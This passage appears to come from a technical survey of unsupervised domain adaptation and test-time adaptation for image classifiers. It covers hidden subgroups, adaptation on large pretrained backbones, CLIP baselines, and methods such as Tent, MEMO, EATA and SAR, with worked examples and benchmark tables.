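In subpopulation shift, the groups that change in frequency may be smaller than the classes and may not be labeled. Suppose a model is right on 95% of cases in a group that makes up 95% of the source, and on 40% of the rest. Its average accuracy on the source is 92%. If the small group grows to half of the target, average accuracy falls to 67.5%, even though the model and the appearance of both groups are unchanged. Measuring accuracy on the worst group would reveal the problem, but this requires group labels. Even methods that train without these labels often use them to choose a model, as in the setup of *ProME* (2026).

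Hidden groups also distort black-box shift estimation. The classifier that flags 90% of positive cases might flag 95% of the common kind and 45% of a rare kind that makes up a tenth of the positives. If the rare kind grows to half of the positives in the target, the classifier flags only 70% of them. If 20% of the target patients are positive, it flags 30% of all patients, and the formula gives 14% positive instead of 20%. If the source labels record the kind of case, the developer can treat each kind as its own class and estimate all the proportions as before. Without such labels, the developer cannot tell from the source data which cases have become more common.

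### A group missing from the source

The problem is harder when a group occurs only in the target. Ying, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation*, consider bird photographs where the source has landbirds on land and on water but waterbirds only on land, while the target also has waterbirds on water. They assume that each combination of bird and background looks the same in the source and target, and that the background of every image is known in both.

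On land, both kinds of bird have source labels, so ordinary label-shift correction works. On water, the source shows only landbirds, and whatever else appears in the target must be a waterbird. Let θ be the share of landbirds among the target's water images, and let r(x) be the frequency of an image x among source landbirds on water, divided by its frequency among all target images on water. Then

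$$\Pr(\text{waterbird} \mid x, \text{water}) = 1 - \theta\, r(x)$$

If θ is 0.5, an image with r = 0.4 has an 80% probability of showing a waterbird, and an image with r = 2 certainly shows a landbird. r can be estimated by training a classifier to distinguish source from target images with water backgrounds. DANN trains a similar classifier but then removes the differences it finds, so it may match the new waterbirds with the landbirds that share their background.

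The share θ is also unknown. Unlabeled data determine it only if some images on water are certain to show landbirds. For those images, r equals 1/θ, its largest possible value. Without such images, different values of θ fit the same data.

In simulations by Ying and colleagues, their method was consistently more accurate than both standard training and a label-shift correction that ignored the background, but the simulated data met the assumption about appearance exactly. To use the method, someone must also record the background of every target image, which takes less expertise than labeling birds but is impossible if nobody knows which attribute matters.

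### Adapting without group labels

Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, do without group labels. They draw ten random subsamples of the source, in the hope that the mix of groups differs between them, and train a simple classifier on each, using features from one shared network. For each target image, a weighted average of the ten predictions serves as the pseudo-label. The final model minimizes its loss under the least favorable conditions within set limits:

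$$\min_{f}\; \max_{\beta}\; \frac{1}{n'}\sum_{\text{target}}\; \max_{\lVert z' - z\rVert \le \epsilon}\; L\Big(f(z'),\; \sum_{k=1}^{10}\beta_k\, p_k(y \mid x)\Big)$$

Here z is the image's feature vector, z′ is a slightly altered copy, and p<sub>k</sub> are the class probabilities from the k-th classifier. The weights β<sub>k</sub> sum to 1 and must stay close to equal. Altering the features helps compensate for having too few target images, and varying the weights helps avoid relying on a single source mixture.

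Kim and colleagues tested the method on three benchmarks with shortcuts: Waterbirds, celebrity photographs and colored digits. Each has four groups, three of which formed the source. The fourth, a minority group, was the target, and in Waterbirds it had only 56 unlabeled images. The table gives target accuracy in percent. GroupDRO minimizes the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, and needs group labels.

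| Method | Waterbirds | Celebrities | Colored digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 48.4 | 35.5 | 0.9 |
| DANN | 35.8 | 23.5 | 0.9 |
| Best of nine earlier adaptation methods | 59.0 | 31.8 | 4.4 |
| GroupDRO, source data only | 61.4 | 63.0 | 3.4 |
| Kim and colleagues, tuned without target labels | 83.3 | 76.0 | 4.9 |
| Kim and colleagues, tuned with target labels | 87.3 | 85.0 | 7.5 |
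| GroupDRO, with labeled target data | 90.6 | 89.3 | 73.1 |

With the last row as the target-supervised bound, the version tuned without target labels has a relative gain of 83% on Waterbirds, 75% on the celebrity images and 6% on the colored digits. The earlier methods were tuned on labeled target images, but on the celebrity images most still did worse than standard training.

The failure on the digits probably comes from the pseudo-labels. If all ten classifiers give the correct class a probability below 50%, so does every weighted average of them. Standard training gets fewer than 1% of the target digits right, so the method has almost no correct predictions to use.

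The two large gains are also hard to interpret. Each group is one combination of class and shortcut, so all the target images in Waterbirds belong to the same class, and a model that predicted that class for every image would score 100%. Higher target accuracy could therefore mean that the model has learned to ignore the background, or only that it has become more likely to predict the target's class. Measuring the same model's accuracy on the three source groups would help to separate these explanations.

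## Adaptation on top of large pretrained vision models

Researchers developed and compared most adaptation methods on ResNet-50, a 2015 network usually pretrained on ImageNet. Much stronger backbones are now available. The claim that a better backbone raises target accuracy is easy to confuse with the claim that it reduces the gain from adaptation.

Strong evidence shows that better backbones raise target accuracy. Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker (2024), in *UDA-Bench*, compared five networks of similar size, all pretrained on ImageNet. Standard training on DomainNet's photographs reached 44.9% accuracy on its clip art with ResNet-50 and 55.5% with Swin-tiny, a small vision transformer. The best adaptation result they cite for ResNet-50 is 54.5%, so switching to Swin-tiny helped about as much as adapting ResNet-50.

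Swin-tiny also did better than ResNet-50 on a natural shift. On GeoNet's scenes, a model trained on American photographs reached 42.5% accuracy on Asian ones with Swin-tiny and 36.1% with ResNet-50. But accuracy on American scenes rose by almost as much, so the drop between the regions stayed at about 21 points.

Larger networks bring larger gains. In *A Broad Study of Pre-training for Domain Generalization and Adaptation*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained the 348-million-parameter ConvNeXt-XL on the ordinary photographs in Office-Home. Without any adaptation, it averaged 83.5% on the other three domains, compared with 72.8% for the best adapted ResNet-50 model they list.

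### What a smaller gain means

Whether adaptation helps less on better backbones is harder to answer, partly because there are several ways to measure a gain. Suppose a model trained with target labels reaches 85%, and an adaptation method gives the following results on two backbones.

| | Older backbone | Newer backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 60% | 80% |
| After adaptation | 68% | 82% |
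| Gain in percentage points | 8 | 2 |
| Gain as a share of source-only accuracy | 13% | 2.5% |
| Gain as a share of the gap to 85% | 32% | 40% |

The gain in points fell by three quarters, but the method closed a larger share of the remaining gap than before. The gain in points matters most to a developer deciding whether adaptation is worth the effort, because the method now prevents two mistakes per 100 images instead of eight. The share of the gap closed is a better guide to whether the method still works.

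The relative gain should be calculated with a separate target-supervised bound for each backbone, because a better network also learns more from target labels. If the newer backbone could reach 92% with those labels, its 2-point gain would close only 17% of the gap. Kalluri and colleagues emphasize the gain as a share of source-only accuracy. That measure exaggerates the decline because it divides a smaller gain by a larger starting accuracy.

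### Gains on older and newer backbones

Kalluri and colleagues re-implemented nine adaptation methods in one framework. When they switched off adaptation in the original code of several methods, the source-only accuracies differed widely. Some code used stronger augmentation or a deeper classifier, for example, so part of the published gains came from these choices.

Maracani, Camoriano and colleagues (2024) tested five source-free methods in *Key Design Choices in Source-Free Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* and averaged the results over four benchmarks of object photographs and drawings, including Office-31 and Office-Home.

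The table shows the best method's gain on each backbone. The *UDA-Bench* gains are approximate because they were converted from rounded percentages of source-only accuracy. The last column uses 100% accuracy in place of a target-supervised bound, so it gives the share of the source-only model's errors that adaptation removed.

| Task | Backbone | Standard training | Gain in points | Errors removed |
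|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, art to products | ResNet-50 | 53.3% | 9.6 | 21% |
| | Swin-tiny | 72.6% | 5.8 | 21% |
| DomainNet, photographs to clip art | ResNet-50 | 44.9% | 9.0 | 16% |
| | Swin-tiny | 55.5% | 3.9 | 9% |
| Source-free, four benchmarks | ResNet-50 | 65.5% | 13.3 | 38% |
| | ViT-Large | 86.0% | 2.5 | 18% |

Adaptation gained fewer points with the better network in all three comparisons. It still removed about a fifth of the errors with either network on the product pictures, but a smaller share with the better network on the clip art. In the source-free comparison, the share of the gap that adaptation closed depends on the accuracy each network could reach with target labels, which is unknown. If both could reach 90%, adaptation would have closed 54% of the gap with ResNet-50 and 61% with ViT-Large, which reverses the order in the table.

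Both studies have weaknesses. Kalluri and colleagues used each method's published settings and stopped training when accuracy on the target test set was highest, which favors all the methods. Maracani and colleagues measured accuracy on the same target images they used for adaptation. Their ViT-Large results also vary widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 8 points for one method on one benchmark.

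### Large gains on bird paintings, none on camera traps

Kim and colleagues applied five methods to Swin-L and ConvNeXt-XL, two large networks pretrained on about 14 million images in 22,000 classes. The next table shows the accuracy of standard training with Swin-L and how many points each method adds or subtracts. CDAN, like CDANN, gives the domain head the class predictions. AFN encourages longer feature vectors, and MDD uses a second classifier to measure the difference between domains.

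| Method | Office-Home | Bird paintings | DomainNet | Wildlife cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 82.8% | 73.0% | 45.1% | 81.4% |
| DANN (2016) | +3.8 | +9.0 | +4.3 | −13.0 |
| CDAN (2018) | +5.6 | +11.3 | +5.3 | +0.1 |
| AFN (2019) | +2.9 | +6.9 | +1.3 | −2.5 |
| MDD (2019) | +3.7 | +10.6 | −3.6 | −0.3 |
| MCC (2020) | +5.5 | −6.3 | +2.0 | −1.9 |

Adaptation helped most on the bird task, where the source is photographs of 200 species and the target is paintings. CDAN gained more than 11 points there with both large networks. On DomainNet, it gained 9 to 10 points on infographics and about 8 on sketches. These targets look unlike most photographs, but an unusual style does not guarantee a large gain. On quick drawings, where standard training reached only about 11%, CDAN lost 0.4 points with Swin-L and gained 2.5 with ConvNeXt-XL. Its domain head relies on class predictions,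 nearly all of which were wrong on these drawings.

On the wildlife cameras, changing the backbone improved results far more than adaptation did. Standard training scored 70.7% with ResNet-50 and 81.4% with Swin-L, while the best adaptation method added only 0.1 points to Swin-L and 1.0 to ConvNeXt-XL. DANN lowered scores by 13 to 15 points. The unlabeled images came from 32 cameras that were not among the 48 test cameras, so the methods were not adapting to the test cameras.

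Kim and colleagues write that all five methods hurt performance on Office-Home's clip art, but this seems to be a mistake. In the table behind the claim, the source-only scores for art and clip art are swapped relative to their other tables. With the scores switched back, every method improved on standard training in all three Office-Home domains, with both networks.

Kim and colleagues' Office-Home results also don't show the gain from adaptation shrinking with a better backbone. With ResNet-50, other researchers got 69.7% using CDAN, which is 5.6 points above the 64.1% that Kim and colleagues got with standard training. With Swin-L, CDAN also gained 5.6 points, which removed 33% of the errors, compared with 16% for ResNet-50. The comparison is rough because the two ResNet-50 results come from different code. On the wildlife task in WILDS, *Okapi* found that a better backbone took FixMatch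 from slightly below standard training to above it.

### Why gains often shrink

On the product pictures, adaptation may have gained fewer points with Swin-tiny than with ResNet-50 only because there were fewer errors to remove, since it removed the same share of errors with both networks. This explanation is weaker for the clip art, where Swin-tiny still misclassified 44% of the images but adaptation gained less than half as many points as with ResNet-50.

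Another possibility is that large pretraining collections already contain images in the target's style. CLIP, which was pretrained on images and captions from the web, can match a standard ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Deng and Jia (2023), in *Universal Domain Adaptation from Foundation Models*, note that CLIP is then 35 points more accurate on sketches but only 6 points more accurate on a newly collected set of photographs. This would be expected if the web images included many drawings. Kim and colleagues also plotted features from networks before any fine-tuning. Photographs and clip art formed separate groups in ResNet-50's features but overlapped in those of Swin-L and ConvNeXt-XL, so there is less difference for feature matching to remove.

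Kalluri and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining data more directly. They pretrained the same ResNet-50 on one million labeled images from ImageNet, Places (scenes) or iNaturalist (wild species). They removed classes and images that overlapped with the bird and scene tasks. The table gives target accuracy after standard training, with the change from MemSAC adaptation in brackets.

| Pretraining images | Photographs to clip art | Bird photographs to drawings | American to Asian scenes |
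|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 41.5% (+9.3) | 50.2% (+12.7) | 34.6% (−1.6) |
| Places | 35.1% (+6.8) | 40.8% (+13.4) | 42.0% (−1.8) |
| iNaturalist | 33.8% (+4.9) | 58.8% (+8.6) | 31.5% (−1.5) |

Pretraining on similar subject matter raised the accuracy of standard training by 6 to 9 points over the next best choice. Its effect on adaptation was less consistent. MemSAC's gain was largest with the best pretraining for clip art but smallest with the best pretraining for birds. On the scenes, MemSAC and the three other methods in this experiment lost accuracy whatever the pretraining. Better features therefore don't always reduce the benefit of adaptation, and they can also give a method more correct predictions to work with.

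Fine-tuning can damage good pretrained features. Deng and Jia compared fine-tuned and frozen networks on a version of VisDA in which the model must also reject objects of unknown classes. On a combined score for both tasks, standard training reached 67.3 with a frozen CLIP but only 8.5 when CLIP was fine-tuned. With DINOv2, a large network pretrained without labels, the score fell from 53.1 to 7.2. A network pretrained on ImageNet scored about the same either way. The collapse probably comes from Deng and Jia's training recipe, because fine-tuning CLIP in GeoNet caused no such collapse. It affected both standard training and adaptation, so it cannot by itself explain why the difference between them would shrink.

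A fault of older networks may also have made adaptation look more useful than it is on newer ones. ResNets use batch normalization, which rescales features with averages collected during training. *Key Design Choices for Double-Transfer in Source-Free Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) reports that networks with batch normalization fail more often, mainly when these averages differ greatly between source and target. Methods that update the network can partly repair this mismatch, which most vision transformers don't have.

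Some methods don't transfer to new architectures. In source-free experiments by Maracani and colleagues, NRC and AAD, which train a model to give neighboring target images similar predictions, gained 12 and 11 points with ResNet-50 but lost 2 and 6 points with ViT-Large. Outdated settings may be part of the problem, but Kim and colleagues found that the best values for the main settings of CDAN and MCC were the same on small and large networks, at least for one pair of domains. Designing a method for transformers doesn't guarantee better results on them. In experiments by Kalluri and colleagues, the transformer-based PMTrans did worse on DomainNet than the older CDAN with the same transformer backbone.

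### More unlabeled images

Collecting more unlabeled target data usually does little to make up for the shrinking gain. Kalluri and colleagues ran adaptation methods with 1% to 100% of the unlabeled images in DomainNet and VisDA. In most cases, a quarter of the images gave accuracy within one point of the full set, with both ResNet-50 and newer networks. On GeoNet's scenes, extra unlabeled images rarely helped and sometimes lowered accuracy.

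Training on all of the labeled source photographs instead of half raised accuracy on clip art by about 9% on average, while doubling the unlabeled clip art in the same way raised it by less than 0.5%. Kalluri and colleagues suggest that the training objectives limit the gain from unlabeled data, since a classifier trained to distinguish the domains also stopped improving after about a quarter of the images.

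They see a contradiction with the theory of Ben-David and colleagues, in which more unlabeled data lower the bound on target error. But the added data reduce only the bound's sampling error. More images of the same kind need not reduce the bound's other terms.

### Frozen features and zero-shot classification

CLIP can classify images without any labeled source data, which gives adaptation a new baseline. It has one encoder for images and another for text. As Dong, Sheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels*, the user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP then compares the image's feature vector f with the vector t<sub>c</sub> for each description:

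$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(f, t_y)/\tau)}{\sum_c \exp(\cos(f, t_c)/\tau)}$$

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and τ controls how concentrated the probabilities are. This is called zero-shot classification because it uses no labeled examples of the task.

Deng and Jia compared it with standard training and three adaptation methods (DANCE, OVANet and UniOT), which trained classifiers on frozen CLIP features. They also proposed CLIP distillation, which trains a classifier to reproduce CLIP's zero-shot probabilities on unlabeled target images and uses the source labels only to set τ. The table gives target accuracy when source and target have the same classes.

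| Method | Office-31 | Office-Home | VisDA | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 91.4% | 83.6% | 76.7% | 71.3% |
| DANCE | 87.7% | 81.7% | 67.9% | 71.7% |
| OVANet | 91.4% | 83.5% | 76.7% | 71.4% |
| UniOT | 92.1% | 85.5% | 84.8% | 73.9% |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 87.7% | 89.1% | 87.6% | 79.5% |
| CLIP distillation | 87.9% | 89.7% | 88.1% | 80.3% |

On VisDA, UniOT scored 8 points higher than standard training, but zero-shot CLIP scored 3 points higher than UniOT without using either the computer-generated source images or the target images. Zero-shot CLIP also beat all three earlier adaptation methods on every dataset except Office-31, where the source labels were useful. Distillation on the target images raised zero-shot accuracy by less than one point.

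The three methods are designed for a harder problem, in which source and target may have different classes, so these results don't test the best methods for identical classes. They did no better with DINOv2, which has no text encoder and so cannot classify images by matching them to text. UniOT gained about one point on Office-31 and Office-Home but lost nearly three on VisDA. According to *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025), far fewer studies have examined adaptation with DINOv2 than with CLIP.

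A very simple method can be enough when the features are good. Maracani and colleagues clustered the target features without updating the network, starting from the average source features of each class, and gave each target image the class of the nearest cluster center. This reached 88.4% accuracy with ViT-Large, the same as the best method that updated the network, but 71.7% with ResNet-50, seven points below the best.

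Recent source-free methods often use CLIP as a second source of pseudo-labels. *Source-Free Domain Adaptation with Vision-Language Prior* (2026) reports that its method, DIFO++, beats zero-shot CLIP and also beats a plain average of CLIP's and the source model's predictions by 6.2%. The plain average was up to 7.2% better than CLIP alone, except on VisDA, where it was 0.9% worse. Both labeled source data and training on the target images can therefore improve on CLIP alone.

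Gains over earlier methods of this kind have become small. *COSMO* (2026) improves on the best previous source-free result by 0.8 points on Office-31, 1.5 on Office-Home and 0.3 on VisDA, and ties on DomainNet-126, a smaller version of DomainNet. It still adapts a ResNet, using guidance from a much stronger CLIP network. An improvement over the source-only ResNet would therefore reflect CLIP's pretraining as well as adaptation, so zero-shot CLIP and a classifier trained on CLIP's features are more informative baselines.

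## How test-time adaptation works

Test-time adaptation changes a trained model during use, based on the unlabeled inputs it receives. In the strict version, which Wang and colleagues call fully test-time adaptation, the method learns only from these inputs and cannot change the model's original training.

Methods also differ in how long an adjustment lasts.

| Version | What the model adapts to | What happens next |
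|---|---|---|
| Single-example | The one input it has to classify | The original model returns for the next input |
| Online | Each input or batch as it arrives | The changes carry over to later inputs |
| Whole-target | All target inputs together | The adapted model classifies all of them |

Test-time adaptation on the whole target dataset uses the same data as source-free adaptation. An online method has little target data at first, so it classifies the first patients' slides with an almost unadapted model.

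### Recomputing normalization statistics

The simplest method needs no training. ResNets and many other image networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale each channel, a feature that the network computes at every position in an image. The layer transforms a value x into

$$x' = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance, γ and β are a learned scale and shift, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. During training, the layer computes μ and σ² from the current batch. In ordinary use, it uses fixed averages from the source data, so a prediction doesn't depend on the other images in the batch.

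The averages that batch normalization stores during training no longer fit if a new scanner makes every slide brighter. Two 2020 papers therefore recomputed them from batches of test images: *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, by Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, and *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, by Nado, Padhy and colleagues.

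Suppose a channel has the value 3 for normal patches and 7 for tumor patches, and the two kinds are equally common in the source. The source mean is then 5 and the standard deviation is 2. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the rest of the network treats positive normalized values as tumor and negative ones as normal.

| Batch of four patches | Raw values | Normalized with source statistics | Normalized with batch statistics |
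|---|---|---|---|
| Two normal, two tumor | 3, 3, 7, 7 | −1, −1, 1, 1 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |
| The same patches, brighter scanner | 7, 7, 11, 11 | 1, 1, 3, 3 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |
| Four tumor, old scanner | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Four normal, old scanner | 3, 3, 3, 3 | −1, −1, −1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The brighter scanner adds 4 to every value, so with source statistics the normal patches look like tumor. Subtracting the new batch mean of 9 cancels the change exactly. But in the last two rows, the batch mean is what distinguishes the classes, so subtracting it gives the network zeros for both tumor and normal tissue. Small differences within the class make the problem worse. If the tumor patches had values of 6.9 and 7.1, the layer would stretch them to −1 and 1, and the network would classify half of them as normal.

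Recomputing the statistics is a simple form of feature matching, since it gives each channel the same mean and variance in the source and the target. It therefore has the same weakness as other feature matching when class proportions change.

Schneider and colleagues reduce the risk by mixing source and target statistics:

$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_S + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_T$$

They mix the variances in the same way. The source statistics count as much as N images, alongside the n images in the batch. With N = 16 and 48 test images, the batch statistics have a weight of three quarters. The brighter normal and tumor patches then get values of −0.5 and 1.5, and a batch of only tumor patches from the old scanner gets 0.5, so the network classifies all of them correctly. With only four test images, the mean only moves from 5 to 5.8, and the brighter normal patches still look like tumor. For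 batches of fewer than 32 images, Schneider and colleagues suggest an N between 8 and 128.

Nado and colleagues also computed the statistics from the first batch of each corrupted test set and reused them for all later batches. Performance fell only slightly, so the statistics mainly have to fit the shift, not the particular batch. A hospital could likewise compute the statistics from one mixed batch of slides and then freeze them, so that no patient's result would depend on which other slides were processed at the same time.

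The images in a batch must also share the same shift. If half are brighter by 4 and half are darker by 4, the mean stays at 5 and subtracting it corrects neither half. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled images with different corruptions together, recomputing the statistics barely changed accuracy. Nado and colleagues mixed as many as 19 corruptions and still found that calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy, improved.

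### Minimizing entropy

Tent, the method by Wang and colleagues, recomputes the statistics and also trains the model during use. It minimizes the average entropy of the predictions in a batch:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_c p_{ic}\log p_{ic}$$

Here p<sub>ic</sub> is the probability that the model gives to class c for input i. In online use, each batch goes through the following steps:

1. The normalization layers compute their means and variances from the batch.
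2. The model predicts a class for every input.
3. Tent computes how each γ and β affects the average entropy and takes one step that lowers it.
4. The next batch starts with the new γ and β.

Tent updates only the scales and shifts, which make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. Without source data, the model's parameters are the only record of what it learned, and changing them freely could destroy that record. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, updating every parameter never improved on the source-only model. But on VisDA, which has a larger distribution shift, updating everything except the final classifier worked better than updating only the scales and shifts.

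Entropy minimization is closely related to self-training. Mummadi, Rambach and colleagues (2021), in *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation*, point out that entropy is the usual classification loss with the model's own probabilities in place of the label. A 70% tumor prediction is therefore used as a soft pseudo-label of 70% tumor and 30% normal. Unlike the self-training algorithms described earlier, Tent has no loss on source labels to limit how much the model changes.

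With two classes, let p be the probability of tumor and s = log(p/(1 − p)) the corresponding score. Each update pushes the score by an amount proportional to

$$-\frac{\partial H}{\partial s} = s\,p\,(1-p)$$

The push is 0 at p = 50%, 0.10 at 60%, 0.22 at 82% (its maximum), and 0.05 at 99%. Suppose the model gives an 82% probability of tumor to a tumor patch with crowded nuclei. The update raises this probability, perhaps by increasing γ in a channel that responds to crowded nuclei. All images share that γ, so the model may now recognize other tumor patches with crowded nuclei that it had narrowly classified as normal.

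Now suppose the model also gives an 82% probability of tumor to a normal patch with a dark stain. The loss and its gradient with respect to the score are the same as before. But this time the update might increase γ in a channel that responds to dark stain, which could make the model classify other dark normal patches as tumor. It would then start the next batch with more errors and greater confidence in them.

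Tent therefore works only if confident predictions are usually correct, each batch resembles the target as a whole, and early errors don't lead to more errors later. Wang and colleagues found that predictions with lower entropy were wrong less often on corrupted photographs from CIFAR-100-C, which supports the first condition. But changes in entropy during adaptation had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with changes in the true loss. When the source-only model was wrong on most target images, as in a transfer from MNIST digits to house numbers, Tent raised the error rate.

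Mummadi and colleagues object that the push shrinks for the most confident predictions, which are usually the most reliable. One of their alternative losses equals −|s| for two classes, so every prediction gets a push of the same size. This makes more use of the reliable predictions, but it also keeps reinforcing confident mistakes.

### Training on a second task

Test-time adaptation can also use signals other than confidence. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) use a second task whose answer is always known. They rotate an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and train the network to predict the angle. The network has a shared encoder with two heads, one for the object's class and one for the angle, and learns both tasks on the source data.

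When a test image arrives, the method updates the shared encoder with ten training steps on the rotation task, using randomly cropped and flipped copies of that image. The class head then predicts the class from the adapted features, and the method discards the changes to the encoder. An online version takes one step per image and keeps the changes. The method is not fully test-time adaptation because the developer must train the rotation head in advance.

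Learning to predict rotations helps classification only if both tasks require similar changes to the encoder. For a small step of size η,

$$L_{\text{class}}(\theta - \eta\nabla L_{\text{rot}}) \approx L_{\text{class}}(\theta) - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{class}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{rot}}$$

The classification loss falls if the product of the two gradients is positive. Sun and colleagues prove a version of this for convex losses. Neural networks don't have convex losses, but in the paper's experiments with them, the average product had a correlation of 0.93 with the improvement in accuracy across 75 corrupted test sets. A developer can't compute the product on unlabeled target data, because the classification gradient depends on the true label.

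In a test on video frames, adaptation helped with dogs and ships but not with airplanes. Many of the airplane frames had black margins that revealed the rotation, and an airplane in an empty sky often has no obvious upright position. Tissue slides have no natural upright position either, so the tumor classifier would need a different second task.

### Agreement across altered copies

Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021), in *MEMO*, adapt to a single image without a second task or any change to source training. Minimizing the entropy of one prediction would be pointless, since the model could simply become certain of the class it already prefers. MEMO instead makes B randomly altered copies of the image and minimizes the entropy of the average prediction:

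$$L = H\!\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} p(y \mid a_b(x))\right)$$

Here a<sub>b</sub> is the b-th random alteration. Suppose the model gives one altered copy of an image a 90% probability of tumor and another 10%. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.33, but their average is 50%, which has the maximum entropy of 0.69. To lower the entropy of the average, the model has to make its predictions for the copies agree. MEMO takes one step on all the model's parameters, classifies the unaltered image, and treats the next image independently.

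As in FixMatch, the alterations must preserve the label. If the model gives every copy the same wrong class, MEMO only makes it more certain of the mistake. But the mistake can't affect predictions for other patients, because MEMO starts from the original model for each image. MEMO also needs extra computation for every image, so it may be too slow when results are urgent.

### How a model collapses to one class

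Entropy reaches its minimum of 0 when the model assigns every input to the same class with certainty. A model can drift toward this useless solution even if it starts by classifying every input correctly. Suppose a batch contains three tumor patches and one normal patch, and the model classifies all four correctly with 82% confidence. For simplicity, let the updates change only a shift b that the model adds to every patch's tumor score.

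| Shift b | Tumor probability, three tumor patches | Tumor probability, normal patch | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 18% | 0.48 |
| 1 | 92% | 38% | 0.37 |
| 2 | 97% | 62% | 0.26 |
| 4 | 99.6% | 92% | 0.09 |

The three tumor patches push the shift up, and the normal patch pushes it down. As the normal patch's predicted tumor probability approaches 50%, its push shrinks to zero. Beyond 50%, all four patches push the model toward predicting tumor. The average entropy falls throughout, so the loss doesn't reveal the error. Increasing the scale of the scores would also lower the entropy, without changing any predicted class, but the loss doesn't favor that solution.

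In online use, the model carries this shift into later batches. Even a balanced batch may then look mostly like tumor to the model and shift it further. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, the 2023 paper that introduced SAR, notes that earlier methods assume a single type of distribution shift, a batch of inputs at each step, and equally common classes. The last assumption fails, for example, when a herd stays in front of a wildlife camera for an hour.

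### Filtering, anchoring and resetting

One remedy is to skip uncertain predictions. *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduces EATA, which adapts only on inputs whose prediction entropy E is below a threshold E<sub>0</sub>, and weights each one by exp(E<sub>0</sub> − E). With a threshold of 0.5, EATA gives a prediction with 95% confidence a weight of 1.35 and skips one with 70% confidence. In a test on noisy photographs, Niu and colleagues found that low-entropy images contributed most to adaptation, and that adding images with very high entropy made the result worse.

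EATA also skips an input if the model's prediction is too similar to a running average of earlier predictions. This is meant to save computation, but it could also limit the influence of a long series of images from one class. Neither filter catches a group of dark normal patches that the model classifies as tumor with high confidence.

SAR filters by entropy too, because uncertain inputs can produce large, noisy gradients. As *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* describes, it also looks for a flat region of the loss:

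$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\;H(x;\theta+\delta)$$

SAR minimizes the highest entropy that any small change δ to the parameters could cause. This favors flat regions, where one bad update should do less damage. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) extends SAR with a bank of prototype features and penalties meant to keep the features from collapsing.

Another approach, used by Mummadi and colleagues, controls the overall mix of predictions by penalizing the difference between their running average and the expected class proportions. This directly discourages collapse but, like the information maximization score, pushes the model toward wrong answers when the true proportions differ from the expected ones.

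Anchoring keeps the model close to its original parameters. EATA adds the penalty

$$\sum_i \omega_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\,o})^2$$

where θ<sub>i</sub><sup>o</sup> is a parameter's original value and ω<sub>i</sub> estimates its importance for source-like data. To estimate the importance, EATA needs a small set of unlabeled inputs from the source distribution, slightly more than the strict setting allows. The main aim is to preserve accuracy on such inputs, which fell after ordinary test-time adaptation. Sun and colleagues see less reason for concern, since a model that receives only target inputs can afford to forget the source. The penalty matters more for a hospital that uses both an old and a new scanner.

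CoTTA (2022), a method for targets that keep changing, combines anchoring with partial resets. It generates pseudo-labels using a slowly changing average of the model's past parameters, so a single bad batch affects them less. After each update, it restores a small random selection of parameters to their source values.

Resetting the whole model after every batch, as in the episodic version of Tent, prevents errors from accumulating but also discards anything useful the model learned from that batch. Each batch must therefore provide enough predictions to learn from on its own. One street photograph can be enough for a model that labels every pixel, but not for a model that assigns a single class to the whole image.

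Replacing batch normalization with group or layer normalization removes a different source of instability. These layers compute their statistics within each image, so a batch of only tumor patches doesn't erase the evidence for tumor as it did in the batch normalization example. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* found fewer failures with these layers, but entropy minimization could still collapse to one class. The disadvantage is that these networks can't cancel a brightness change by recomputing batch statistics. In tests by Schneider and colleagues, ResNets with group normalization handled corrupted images better than unadapted ResNets with batch normalization, but worse than batch-normalized ResNets with recomputed statistics.

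## Test-time adaptation on corrupted images and on natural shifts

Test-time adaptation achieves its largest gains on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of 50,000 ImageNet photographs damaged by software. Its 15 main corruptions include noise, blur, weather effects such as fog, and digital effects such as heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Yu, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) compared 13 methods at the highest severity, with a batch size of 64 for nearly all online methods. The table gives average accuracy in percent for a convolutional network and a vision transformer.

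| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.2 | 31.6 |
| Recomputed batch statistics | 31.7 | n/a |
| CoTTA | 38.9 | 44.4 |
| Tent | 43.8 | 51.1 |
| SAR | 45.9 | 63.3 |
| EATA | 48.3 | 64.8 |

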